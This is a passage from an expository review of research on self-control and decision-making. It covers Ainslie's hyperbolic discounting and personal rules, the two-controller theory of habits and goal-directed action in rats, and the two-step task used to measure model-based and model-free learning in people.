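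Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this effect, which Ainslie calls bundling, on undergraduates in 2001. They first used an auction to find the smallest early sum that each student would definitely prefer to a larger, later one. They then offered five such choices at weekly intervals. Some students chose each week, while others decided all five at the first session but received the money on the same dates. Ainslie reports that a much larger proportion took the larger sums when they decided all five together. The pattern was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza.

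Ainslie and Monterosso found a similar effect in rats in 2003, using sugar water. They set the amounts so that each rat was nearly indifferent between a smaller, sooner drink and a larger, later one. The rats took the larger drink more often when one choice fixed the next three trials than when they chose trial by trial. In the table, three rounds are not quite enough to favor the larger reward, but those amounts are further from indifference. If the smaller reward is 55 instead of 60, two rounds are enough, since the smaller rewards are then worth 68.75 in total and the larger ones 70.

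The rat experiment shows that bundling doesn't depend on culture or on any idea of willpower. It doesn't show whether people bundle choices without an experimenter doing it for them. A third group of students in Kirby and Guastello's study bears on this question. They chose week by week, but the experimenters told them to treat each choice as the best guide to all the others. Their patience fell between that of the other two groups. In 2010, Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, including Ainslie, tried a similar design with students, half of them smokers, who faced four choices two weeks apart. Both the binding decision and the suggestion alone made the smokers more patient, but neither had this effect on the non-smokers. Perhaps the non-smokers were already restraining themselves, as Ainslie proposes, but the experiment doesn't show this. By 2021 Ainslie was describing the results of both studies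 as "not dramatic", which he attributed to short series and small rewards.

### Just this once

Outside the laboratory, a drinker doesn't have to decide all four rounds at once. At noon on Monday she can plan to take the 60 today and the 100 in every later round. This plan is worth 60 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1 = 101.6, more than either total in the last row of the table. On Thursday she will face the same choice and make the same plan, so she will take the 60 every time while intending to take the 100 from the next round on.

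Ainslie's solution draws on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If the players expect to meet repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice, because defecting today may lead the other player to defect later. Ainslie models the relation between a person's present and expected future choices as a repeated game of this kind and calls it intertemporal bargaining. For example, on Monday a drinker wants to abstain on Thursday but would like to make an exception for Monday.

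Thursday's drinker can't take revenge on Monday's, so retaliation cannot be what keeps Monday's in line. Ainslie puts self-prediction in its place:

1. On Monday the drinker sees her choice as evidence of how she will choose in similar cases later.
2. If she drinks, she expects less of her own sobriety for the rest of the month.
3. On Thursday she then has less to protect by abstaining, so she is more likely to drink, and that lowers her expectations further.
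4. If she foresees this on Monday, the whole series of later rewards depends on one glass. Her options are now worth 89.6 and 91.6, and she abstains.

When she treats a class of choices in this way, she has what Ainslie calls a personal rule.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much one lapse has to lower her confidence. On Monday, abstaining is worth 10 less to her than drinking. Choosing the larger reward in the next three rounds is worth 12 more to her than choosing the smaller. Abstaining on Monday is therefore worthwhile only if a lapse would cut her chance of holding out in each later round by more than 10/12, or about 83 percentage points. With nine later rounds, the gain rises to 22.9 and the threshold falls to about 44 points. A longer horizon makes the bargain much easier to keep, but one drink still has to greatly reduce her chance of holding out later. This may be why, on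 Ainslie's account, people who rely on resolve come to treat a single lapse as a catastrophe.

Ainslie finds support for this in the collapse of confidence that often follows a first lapse in alcoholics, dieters and smokers. A 1977 experiment found that alcoholics' craving followed the belief that they had drunk alcohol, not the alcohol itself. Ainslie also relies on Monterosso's thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, refusing the cigarette is pointless. If the angel says that she will never smoke again after today, smoking it is harmless. The cigarette's physical effects are the same in every case, but refusing it makes sense only if her future smoking is undecided, so it must matter to her as a precedent.

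But people don't always notice that they are setting precedents. In a 2019 experiment, two hundred adults did long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart, and said beforehand how much they intended to do and how much they expected to. They showed little awareness that their first performance could help them predict their second. Ainslie responds that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions.

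Bargaining needs a clear line between keeping a rule and breaking it, since otherwise every occasion can be an exception. A drinker may tell herself that New Year's Eve doesn't count, but then her birthday may not count either, or Saturdays. The line between some drinking and none is easy to see, but a dieter has no such line because everyone has to eat. Ainslie cites figures that fit this, with about half of alcoholics eventually quitting but only about 5% of overweight dieters keeping the weight off. But food and alcohol differ in many other ways, including how the body responds to going without them.

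### The free rider

A free rider benefits from something a group provides without contributing to it. The political theorist Elster (1985), in *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem*, compared this problem to weakness of will in a single person. A smoker can reason today that one cigarette adds almost nothing to her risk of cancer, that she gets all the pleasure from it, and that her future selves can abstain instead. If she reasons this way every day, she never quits.

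Elster drew on Ainslie for much of his discussion of self-control, but his endnotes contain two problems for the bargain. First, in a game with many players, the conditions under which each will cooperate if the others do are so demanding that cooperation is unlikely except by accident. Second, if the players know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

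*A Selectionist Model of the Ego* describes a game that Ainslie played with a conference audience in 2003. He went along the rows and let each person say "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting earned the speaker one euro, while cooperating earned ten cents for the speaker and ten cents for everybody else in the room. He said that he would stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people had played, so nobody could reason backward from a known last move, just as a smoker doesn't usually know which cigarette will be the last.

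Free riding remains tempting because a cooperator gives up 90 cents and comes out ahead only if her example produces more than nine cooperative moves that would not have happened otherwise. Ainslie hopes that each move is conspicuous enough just after a player makes it to strongly influence the next player. When he and his colleagues had recovering addicts play the game for real money, social pressure affected their play more than the money did. One person's successive choices should influence each other more reliably than strangers' choices do, because a drinker has the same tastes and memories on Thursday as on Monday, and Monday's choice helps her predict Saturday's better than a stranger's choice would.

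But evidence about what she will do isn't obviously a reason for doing it. Scott-Kakures presses this worry, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. If the drinker abstains on Tuesday because she abstained on Monday, she seems to be forecasting her behaviour rather than deliberating about it. Ainslie replies that a past defection realistically shows that later selves won't cooperate, which removes much of the present incentive to cooperate and so has the same effect as retaliation. The reply explains why a drinker might give up after a lapse. Whether it gives Monday's drinker a good reason to abstain depends on whether her confidence helps to determine what she does on Thursday. If it does, abstaining on Monday can help her abstain on Thursday. If her character has already settled what she will do, abstaining on Monday only gives her a more flattering view of her character.

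On the second assumption, high and low confidence can each sustain themselves, and the same person with the same rewards could settle into either. Ainslie accepts this. He thinks that a person's choices therefore cannot be predicted, even in principle, from their prior incentives, and that economists have avoided his theory partly for this reason.

A problem from the last section returns here, because someone has to compare the series of larger rewards with the series of smaller ones. Elster admitted that his own argument raises the question of who makes this comparison, and called his neglect of it perhaps the argument's main gap. Ainslie can say that the comparison is part of the ordinary process of valuing rewards, since even rats respond to bundles. But the rats in that experiment didn't have to recognise that separate choices belong to one series, as a person does with today's drink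 and next week's. It seems to be the whole person who recognises this, so the explanation could again end up relying on a clever homunculus.

### Planners, doers and the brain scanner

Many economists treat the two sides of the conflict as different in kind. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a farsighted "planner" who makes policy and a shortsighted "doer" who has to carry it out. David Laibson's model of the 1990s, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic or β–δ discounting, produces reversals more simply. An immediate reward keeps its full value, while a reward D days away is worth βδᴰ times its amount. Here δ (delta) works like γ, and β (beta) is a number below 1 that lowers the value of any reward that isn't immediate.

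With β and δ both at 0.7, 60 now is worth more than 100 tomorrow (60 against 49). When both are three days further off, the 100 is worth more (16.8 against 14.4), as with the hyperbola. However, even in an endless series of these choices, three days apart, the smaller rewards are worth more in total (81.9 against 74.6). If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.99, two rounds are enough to make the larger rewards worth more (97.5 against 89.1). So a β–δ discounter can benefit from bundling only if she is already patient about everything except the present moment. Ainslie grants this, and says that a theory of self-control has to explain such patience, since we are born with steep discount curves.

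Supporters of the β–δ model have often attributed the extra weight people give immediate rewards to "visceral" states such as hunger, craving or anger. This fits the many experiments in which arousal makes people choose the sooner reward. It fits less well with procrastination, which involves no such arousal, or with reversals in which both rewards are far away. Ainslie mentions participants who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three, but often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Neither choice includes an immediate reward, so the basic β–δ formula gives no reversal.

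Brain imaging at first seemed to locate the planner and the doer in different parts of the brain. Samuel McClure and colleagues reported in 2004 that parts of the limbic system, an evolutionarily old set of structures, were especially active when a reward was imminent, while areas of the prefrontal cortex responded to rewards at every delay. In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that the areas that track value respond to delayed rewards too. Ainslie, who has a stake in the matter, says their work shows that all such areas discount delayed prospects at the same rate.

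On these data, Kable and Glimcher have the stronger argument. A brain area that registered how much a reward was worth to a person would also respond more strongly to money available today, because that money is worth more to her. McClure's pattern therefore doesn't require a separate impulsive valuation system. A single valuation system would fit Ainslie's marketplace, but it would not show that interests exist or that they bargain, since an exponential discounter could also have one.

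Ainslie's broader complaint is that the economists' models leave out how a person resists a temptation that is immediately available. In some models, the planner restricts the doer's choices beforehand, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. In others, the planner has a reserve of willpower that control uses up like fuel, so stronger control should use more of it. But Ainslie points to Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath, though they do on other days, and who report that abstaining then takes little effort. People who are surest that they will not give in seem to find resisting easiest.

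### Effort, suppression and the commentators of 2021

By 2021 Ainslie's account included something more like a planner. He now divides willpower into resolve, which is the bargaining described so far, and suppression, which keeps attention away from a temptation or blocks its revaluation. He compares resolve to saving an unpopular measure in a legislature by attaching it to a larger and more popular bill, and suppression to saving it by having the chairman refuse to recognise the opposition.

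Some of the evidence for suppression is causal. When experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the upper side of the frontal lobe, people chose the smaller, sooner reward more often, even though their valuations of the two rewards did not change. This result is hard to reconcile with a pure marketplace, in which the highest bid wins. Ainslie answers that the choice of whether to use suppression is itself made in the marketplace, like any other. He adds that suppression is unstable because people keep reconsidering whether it is worth the effort.

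Twenty-six commentaries accompanied the article. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction between resolve and suppression but deny that resolve can be effortless, arguing that the supposed examples are habits left over from earlier efforts of resolve. That would cover the Sabbath smokers, and it is hard to see what observation could show which description is right, since Ainslie himself says that successful resolve ends up feeling like habit. *Willpower is overrated*, another commentary, questions how much resisting achieves in daily life. In some field studies resisting mostly works, while in another it succeeded in fewer than half of attempts.

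Don Ross questions the foundation of Ainslie's theory in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021). He thinks Ainslie gives too much weight to delay, because animals in the wild seldom face choices that differ only in when they get to eat. Delay usually brings uncertainty, and people have had to learn from their culture how to turn uncertainty into risks they can calculate.

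Uncertainty alone can make a discount curve steep at first and flatter later. Suppose a reward has, with equal probability, either a 10% or a 90% chance of falling through on each day of waiting, and a person applies no other discount. The reward's average chance of surviving is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 after one day and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 after two. The first day of waiting halves the reward's value, but the second lowers it by only 18% of what is left, since a promise that has survived one day is probably one of the safe ones. Ainslie replies that laboratory animals show hyperbolic curves over delays of seconds, after many trials in which they could learn exactly what was coming. He allows that discounting may have evolved as a stand-in for risk, but calls this a plausible "just-so story".

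### When the curve may be a mistake

A different challenge is that people may discount exponentially but make random errors in valuing rewards, as economists have long suggested, so that they sometimes pick the wrong one. Ainslie has a good answer to this version. With γ = 0.9, the gap in value between the 60 and the 100 is 30 when the smaller reward is available now, but only 21.9 three days earlier. Random errors should therefore cause fewer switches to the smaller reward when it is close, but experiments regularly show more.

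The economists Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea have more recently argued that the complexity of valuing delayed rewards can make choices look hyperbolic. A toy example, which is not their model, shows how this could happen without random errors. A person discounts at γ = 0.9 per day but finds the compounding hard, so she estimates a delayed reward's value as midway between the correct value and half the sum on offer. Offered 75 today or 100 tomorrow, she values the 100 at 70, midway between 90 and 50, and takes the 75. When both rewards are ten days further off, she values the 75 at 31.8 and the 100 at 40.7, and chooses the 100. If she calculated correctly, she would choose the 100 both times. Ainslie's answer to the argument from random error doesn't apply here, because the person's errors always pull her estimates toward half the sum, which exaggerates how much the first day's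 delay reduces a reward's value.

If this is what happens in experiments with money, she takes the 75 because she has miscalculated, not because a short-term interest has won, and a calculator would help her more than a personal rule. Much of the evidence that people discount hyperbolically would then be evidence about mental arithmetic. The pigeons are harder to explain this way, since they learn from waiting and eating and don't have to calculate compound interest. Even if a pigeon's sense of a delay also drifts toward the middle, a drift built into how the bird values food would produce the same temporary preferences, and the bird would still have a reason to peck the key that removes the temptation.

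Bargaining might not even require a hyperbolic discount curve. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole used the β–δ curve in a 2004 model and still arrived at self-enforcing personal rules. They assumed that people remember the strength of past urges poorly, and so judge their own willpower from what they have done. A drinker in their model has the same reason as Ainslie's drinker to worry about Monday's glass, because on Thursday she will remember drinking it more clearly than how much she wanted it.

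## Habits, goals and the two-controller theory, 1981 to 2005

Ainslie divided the mind into interests with different aims. Neuroscientists who study lever pressing in rats have mostly divided it into two methods of pursuing the same rewards. The neuroscientists' division grew out of an old argument about what an animal learns when it is trained to work for food.

### Thorndike against Tolman

Drummond and Niv explain that in the stimulus-response view of Edward Thorndike, a pioneer of animal psychology, food works by "stamping in" a connection between the lever and the press but is not part of what the animal learns. On this view, a rat presses because it sees the lever and has learned nothing about the pellets. Tolman thought that the animal learns which actions lead to which outcomes and links these relations into something like a map.

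Both theories predict that a rat will press more as training goes on. To tell them apart, Tolman's side looked for things rats had learned that reward could not have reinforced. Besides the rats that explored a maze without food, Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment with salt. Thirsty rats that were not short of salt learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned the salt solution pressed more than the others, even though the lever now delivered nothing. Both groups had been relieving the same thirst, so the rats must have learned something about what the lever delivered when its saltiness was of no use to them.

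At a junction in a maze, rats often hesitate and look back and forth between the paths. Tolman found that the rats that did this more were better learners, and that rats did it less as training went on. Psychologists took the decline as a sign that the rats had stopped searching a mental map and begun to act more automatically. If so, Tolman's theory could fit a rat early in training and Thorndike's could fit the same rat later.

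Mazes were poorly suited to testing this, because an experimenter can't easily control what a rat responds to in one. The rat may be using a special sense of geometry, or simply approaching whatever it associates with food. Later researchers therefore switched to levers and chains.

### What makes an action goal-directed

This work led to a definition of an action as goal-directed if the animal acts on knowledge of what the action leads to and wants that outcome at the time. In *Actions and Habits* (2018), the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Omar Pérez put these two conditions in everyday terms, as a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for the outcome. Bennett and Hacker would reserve the words "belief" and "desire" for the whole animal. Dickinson and Pérez apply them to the rat's action, but hold that one of two systems inside the rat controls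 that action.

Turner and Balleine's method, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, tests the role of the animal's desire for the food. Before the test, the experimenter either makes the animal sick or lets it eat its fill of that food.

The other test breaks the link between action and outcome. Suppose a rat has a 0.1 probability of getting a pellet in each second that it presses, and no chance in a second when it doesn't. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the probability is 0.1 whether or not the rat presses. Pressing now gains the rat nothing, and a rat that knows this should press less. A rat that learns as Thorndike proposed should carry on, because pellets still follow presses and keep strengthening the connection.

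The devaluation test distinguishes model-based from model-free learning more clearly than the free-pellet test does. The rat learns something new from free pellets while it is at the lever, so a model-free learner that stored separate values for pressing and waiting would learn a higher value for waiting and eventually press less too. In a devaluation test, such a learner has no chance to update its stored values.

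### From action to habit

In their first experiments on food aversion, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. In a test without food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Feeling generally unwell can't explain the difference, since both groups had acquired an aversion. The result was the same whether the two foods came on separate days or alternated within each session, and later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

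So a rat may press because of what it expects to get. Some pressing survived the aversion, however, and Dickinson speculated that this remainder was habit. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that the amount of training made the difference. Moderately trained rats pressed less for a spoiled food, and extensively trained rats kept pressing. In the rat experiments, "moderate" can mean four daily sessions and "extensive" fifteen. (Extra training has been a much less reliable way to produce habits in people.)

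Extensive training doesn't always have this effect. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, the 2005 paper by Daw, Niv and Dayan that became the standard theory, drew attention to two exceptions. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that rats with two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. Peter Holland showed the contrast within a single study in 2004. His overtrained rats kept working for a devalued food if they had learned one action for one food, but worked less for it if they had learned two actions for two foods. Drummond and Niv suggest two possible reasons. Each of the two actions gets half as much practice, or the actions may have nearly equal cached values, so that the rat has to think about the foods to choose between them.

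The other exception concerns how close an action is to the food. In 2003, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found that once their food had lost its value, overtrained rats entered the food tray, or magazine, less often but pressed the lever as before. Nelson and Killcross later found the same split in rats given amphetamine. Daw and his co-authors called the evidence for this exception "perhaps less persuasive", because the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the intact rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and few other studies had reported magazine entries after long training.

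The food schedule also affects whether habits form. Experimenters who want habits usually use an interval schedule, on which a pellet becomes available after an unpredictable delay and the next press delivers it. Suppose the delay averages 60 seconds. A rat that presses at random moments, ten times a minute, takes another 6 seconds on average to collect each pellet, so it gets 60/66 = 0.91 pellets a minute. Doubling its pressing raises this only to 60/63 = 0.95. On a schedule that delivers a pellet for one press in ten, the same change would raise the rate from 1 pellet a minute to 2.

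Pérez and Dickinson later built a theory on this difference in *A theory of actions and habits*. They propose that goal-directed control depends on the correlation between the rate of acting and the rate of reward, which is weak on an interval schedule. Habit strength depends on the prediction error when food closely follows the response. In their theory the outputs of the two systems add up, so both can contribute to a single press, whereas in Daw and his co-authors' theory only one system at a time supplies the value of an action.

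### Damage in both directions

The striatal result described earlier, in which damage made overtrained rats work less for a spoiled food, comes from Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*. They trained rats on interval schedules to press a lever for sucrose, then spoiled the sucrose with lithium chloride. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum pressed less for the spoiled sucrose, but rats that had undergone sham surgery did not. The lithium reduced how much sucrose the rats consumed by a similar amount in both groups, so the damage had not simply made them more averse to it.

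Dopamine seems to be part of this system. Neurons in the midbrain release it into the striatum, and their activity resembles the reward prediction error of model-free learning. In *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation* (2005), Faure, Haberland and colleagues found that destroying some of this dopamine supply prevented rats from forming habits.

Damage to the back part of the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the midline of the brain, has the opposite effect. Yin, Ostlund and colleagues (2005), in *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, trained rats to press two levers for two different foods, which normally keeps rats sensitive to what each lever delivers. Rats with earlier damage to this region did not adjust when a food lost its value or when the link between pressing and food broke down. Damage to the prelimbic cortex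 had similar effects, and rats with this damage ignored the value of their food whether they had little training or a lot. Dolan and Dayan add that rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex responded to the food's value in both cases.

Perhaps the most informative result came from Coutureau and Killcross, who temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex in overtrained rats that were pressing a lever out of habit. The rats became sensitive to the value of their food again. They had no time to relearn the task, so the goal-directed system had apparently survived training, and the rats must have kept their knowledge of what the lever delivered even when it had no visible effect on their behavior.

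These findings don't divide the brain neatly into a goal-directed system and a habit system. Prelimbic damage disrupts goal-directed action only if it happens before training, which suggests that the region helps the rat learn what its actions lead to and isn't needed afterwards. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum disrupts goal-directed action even when it happens after training. The infralimbic cortex and the dorsolateral striatum are both necessary for habits, but they have no known direct connection. Damage to part of the amygdala or to the taste cortex also makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but a rat without its taste cortex may still be able to plan and only fail to remember how good or bad the food was.

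### Why have two controllers?

Daw and his co-authors asked why a brain would keep two ways of choosing, and which should prevail when they disagree. They proposed that both controllers serve "identical rational ends" but that each is more accurate in some circumstances, so the brain should use whichever is likely to be more accurate at the moment. Economists, by contrast, had often described such conflicts as a struggle between reason and impulse, much like the planner and the doer in models of self-control.

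Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) call model-based control "tree search", because the animal's possible futures branch like a tree, and model-free control "caching". They define the value of an action as the probability that it will eventually lead to a food the rat wants, provided the rat chooses well from then on. Each controller keeps a probability distribution for each value rather than a single number. The distribution describes how plausible each possible value is given the rat's experience. Its mean is the controller's estimate, and its variance measures the controller's uncertainty.

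This uncertainty differs from risk. Suppose a rat begins by treating every probability of reward between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then presses 8 times and gets 4 pellets. Bayes' rule gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.023 for that probability. After 80 presses and 40 pellets, the mean is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.003. The outcome of the next press is as hard to predict as before, but the rat now has a much more precise estimate of the probability of reward.

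The two controllers become certain at different speeds because they use experience differently. Suppose a rat presses the lever, hears the food drop, enters the magazine and eats. If the tree started by giving each of the two steps a 1/2 chance of working, its value for the press was 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. One success raises each chance to 2/3, by the same rule as above, and immediately raises the value of the press to 0.44. The cache at first learns nothing about the press, because value passes back from the magazine to the press only on later rounds. Daw and colleagues gave both controllers the same uncertainty at the start, and in every simulation the tree was more certain early in training.

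This advantage never quite disappears. The simulated learner assumes the world may change, so it gradually gives old experience less weight, and the uncertainty of both controllers levels off above zero. The cache's uncertainty levels off higher because it uses data less efficiently. If nothing else mattered, the tree would always be the more reliable guide, and rats would never form habits.

The deciding factor is the difficulty of searching. In a realistic problem, a brain can't follow every branch, so it skips some, and errors build up with each step ahead. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as computational noise, extra variance that they add to the tree's estimates with each step of search. They add almost none to the cache, because it only recalls a stored number.

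For each action, the arbitration rule uses the mean of whichever of the two estimates has the smaller variance. The simulated rat then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is that mean and β sets how strongly the rat prefers the better action. With β = 2.5, a rat choosing between a press worth 0.9 and an alternative worth 0.1 presses 88% of the time. If devaluation lowers the value of the press to 0.1, the rat presses half of the time.

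### The lever and the magazine

Daw and colleagues simulated this rat for about a hundred rewarded trials and averaged the results over 250 runs. To see why the results differ for the lever and the magazine, suppose each step of search adds 0.004 (a made-up number) to the tree's variance. Evaluating a magazine entry takes one step and evaluating a lever press takes two.

| Action | Tree (limited data + search noise) | Cache (limited data) | Controller used |
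|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early in training | 0.020 + 0.008 = 0.028 | 0.040 | Tree |
| Lever, after long training | 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.014 | 0.012 | Cache |
| Magazine, after long training | 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.010 | 0.012 | Tree |
| Lever, long training, two actions and two foods | 0.012 + 0.008 = 0.020 | 0.024 | Tree |

Early in training, most of the uncertainty comes from lack of data, and the tree handles scarce data better than the cache. Training reduces this uncertainty but not the noise from searching the tree, so for the lever the cache eventually becomes more reliable. The magazine is one step closer to the food, so searching adds noise only once, which is too little to cancel the tree's advantage. In the last row, the rat has spread its experience over twice as many actions, so it has half as much relevant data, which roughly doubles the variance from lack of data. This hurts the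 cache more than the tree.

When Daw and colleagues devalued the food in the simulation, only the tree's values fell. The simulated rat therefore pressed less after moderate training, pressed as before after long training, and avoided the magazine in both cases. With two actions and two foods, it remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Real rats show the same pattern, and the model reproduces all of it with one principle, that the more certain controller supplies the value. The model also accounts for brain damage. If an overtrained rat loses its cache, the tree supplies the value even though it is the less certain controller.

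The principle also predicted that a demanding second task should push behaviour towards caching, and that unexpected changes in the rules should push it back towards tree search, because less of the earlier data would still be relevant. Caching should do relatively well where one situation leads at random to many others, and tree search where many situations lead to one.

### A rival account of the far and near actions

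Actions near to and far from a reward can differ for another reason. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the two in the opposite order. The rats worked first for water and then, in a single final session, for sucrose. Half received lithium chloride, which causes sickness, immediately after that session. The others received it six hours later, too late to associate the sickness with the sucrose. The next day, with no reward available, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats treated immediately performed the second less often.

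In another experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately, and half of them then tasted sucrose again before the test. Those that had tasted it did less of the first action, but the taste had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues call this "incentive learning". They think that a rat doesn't know it has turned against sucrose until it tastes some again, so until then it plans with outdated information, although its behaviour looks like habit. For the second action, which is next to the food, they propose a Pavlovian process, in which the animal's reaction to cues associated with food drives its behaviour whatever the action achieves.

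If they are right, the rat's behavior at the magazine is weak evidence about tree search, and half of the simulation explains something that isn't planning. Daw and colleagues interpret the same results as showing that the rat already has some idea that the sucrose is bad, and that tasting it makes the tree's estimate more certain, so the tree takes over from the cache. The two accounts make different predictions about a rat whose habit system has been disabled. Daw and colleagues predict that it will work less for the sucrose without tasting it again, because the cache no longer competes with the tree, whereas on the incentive-learning account the rat would still need the taste.

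The prediction is good because it could prove their theory wrong. One result is awkward for their account, because some of the rats that needed the extra taste had earned sucrose in only one session, when the tree's estimates should have been much more certain than the cache's. For the cache to stay in control, the sickness must have made the tree's estimate of the sucrose's value very uncertain. That is possible, but the theory gives no independent way to measure this uncertainty.

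### How much the theory leaves open

Daw and colleagues simplified the task heavily. Their simulated rat makes one choice at a time, and every press delivers food. The model has no clock, so it can't distinguish an interval schedule from one based on the number of presses, although this difference affects whether real rats form habits. Daw and colleagues matched the direction of the results but didn't try to fit the rates of pressing, saying the data were too qualitative for that. A different theory in which practice shifts control from one learner to another could match the same directions.

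If the computational noise is set to zero in the table above, the tree supplies the value in every row and no habit forms. Planning is probably error-prone, but nobody had measured how much error a rat adds with each planning step. The shift to habit, the main thing the theory was meant to explain, therefore depends on a quantity that the modellers assumed.

Daw and colleagues treated the controllers as completely separate to isolate their idea, but acknowledged that the two are less separate in real brains. Dopamine reaches the prefrontal cortex as well as the striatum, and they called its role in the tree-search controller "wholly unresolved". They also thought it more accurate to describe a competition between two loops, each running through both cortex and striatum, than one between the cortex and the striatum.

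The arbitration rule was a proposal about what a brain ought to do, and no one had observed a brain doing it. The arbiter only has to find the smaller of two variances, so the rule doesn't bring back a homunculus that weighs the rat's options. The difficult part is estimating those variances accurately. Read literally, the rule also saves no effort, because the tree search has to finish before it can be rejected as too noisy. Daw and colleagues suggest that a better arrangement is the mixture of search and cached values that engineers use, with the brain comparing uncertainties at each step to decide when to stop searching. It is then harder to say which controller chose the action.

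They proposed two possible locations for an arbiter. One is the infralimbic cortex, since inactivating it returns control to the tree-search system although it isn't traditionally part of the habit system. The other is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that researchers associate with detecting errors and conflict. To find out which controller is in charge, they recommended recording from both systems at once. Activity in each should reflect its own preferred action even when the other is in control, and the animal's behaviour should match the activity of the controlling system.

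The best recordings available in 2005 did not settle the question. Anitha Pasupathy and Earl Miller had trained monkeys to associate pictures with eye movements and then repeatedly reversed the correct answers. Neurons in the striatum adjusted quickly after each reversal, which suggests that the striatum was in control, but the monkeys' improvement followed the slower change in the prefrontal cortex. The task also combined long practice, which should favour the cache, with frequent reversals, which should favour the tree. The recorded part of the striatum may correspond to the dorsomedial region in rats, which would make it part of the tree. Researchers began to look for the arbiter only in later experiments with people.

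## Measuring the mixture and finding what arbitrates, from 2010

A devaluation test measures a rat's behavior at one moment. If two controllers contribute to ordinary choices, a better test would track both over hundreds of choices by the same individual. Researchers began doing this with people around 2010. They also looked for what determines how much each controller contributes at a given moment, a process they call arbitration.

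### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a game for this purpose. Seventeen adults in a brain scanner each played about 200 rounds for money, keeping a fifth of their winnings. A round began with a choice between two boxes, A and B. Box A led to one pair of options, X, 70% of the time and to another pair, Y, 30% of the time. Box B did the reverse. The participant then picked one option from the pair and won either a pound coin or nothing. Each of the four options had its own chance of paying, which drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning. They knew from the start that each box led mainly to one pair and that this would never change, but they had to find out which pair each box usually led to.

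Rare transitions make it possible to tell the two kinds of learning apart. If a road closure diverts a bus past an excellent café, a passenger who simply repeats what turned out well will take the same bus next time, while one who thinks about the routes will take the bus that normally stops at the café.

| Last round, after choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Leans toward A | Leans toward A |
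| Common transition, nothing | Leans toward B | Leans toward B |
| Rare transition, coin | Leans toward A | Leans toward B |
| Rare transition, nothing | Leans toward B | Leans toward A |

To put numbers on the third row, let every value start at 0 and set the learning rate to 1, so that each outcome completely replaces the old value. A participant chooses A, reaches Y by a rare transition and wins a coin worth 1. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the coin, so A is now worth 1 and B is still worth 0. A model-based learner credits Y and works back through the transition probabilities:

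- A: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- B: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

The hybrid model that Daw and his co-authors fitted to the choices mixes the two sets of values with a weight w:

Q = wQ(MB) + (1 − w)Q(MF)

Here A is worth 0.3w + (1 − w), or 1 − 0.7w, and B is worth 0.7w. The two are equal when w = 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The participant should repeat A if w is smaller than this and switch to B if it is larger.

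In this sum, the coin acts directly on A's stored value. The fitted model also includes a slower route, in which the coin first raises the value of the option at Y, and that value passes back to A on later rounds. A parameter λ (lambda) sets how much of the coin's effect reaches A immediately. The median participant had a λ of 0.57. With that λ, the model-free learner values A at 0.57, and the switch to B happens at a weight of about 0.59.

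People choose with some randomness, so a planner's influence appears as a change in how often they repeat a box. Participants' choices showed both kinds of learning. Winning made them more likely to repeat a box, as reinforcement predicts, but this effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The median weight on model-based values was 0.39, and the middle half of participants had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. In the worked trial with λ = 1, a participant with the median weight would value A at 0.73 and B at 0.27. If the coin had followed a common transition, she would have valued them at 0.88 and 0.12. She would usually repeat A in both cases, but less often after the rare transition.

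Individual participants varied a good deal. Reward had a clear positive effect on repeating in 14 of the 17, and the interaction with the transition was clear in 10, but only seven showed both. The weight can also be hard to interpret because Daw and colleagues held it constant for each person. Someone who planned carefully on some rounds and relied on stored values on the rest could get much the same weight as someone who blended the two on every round.

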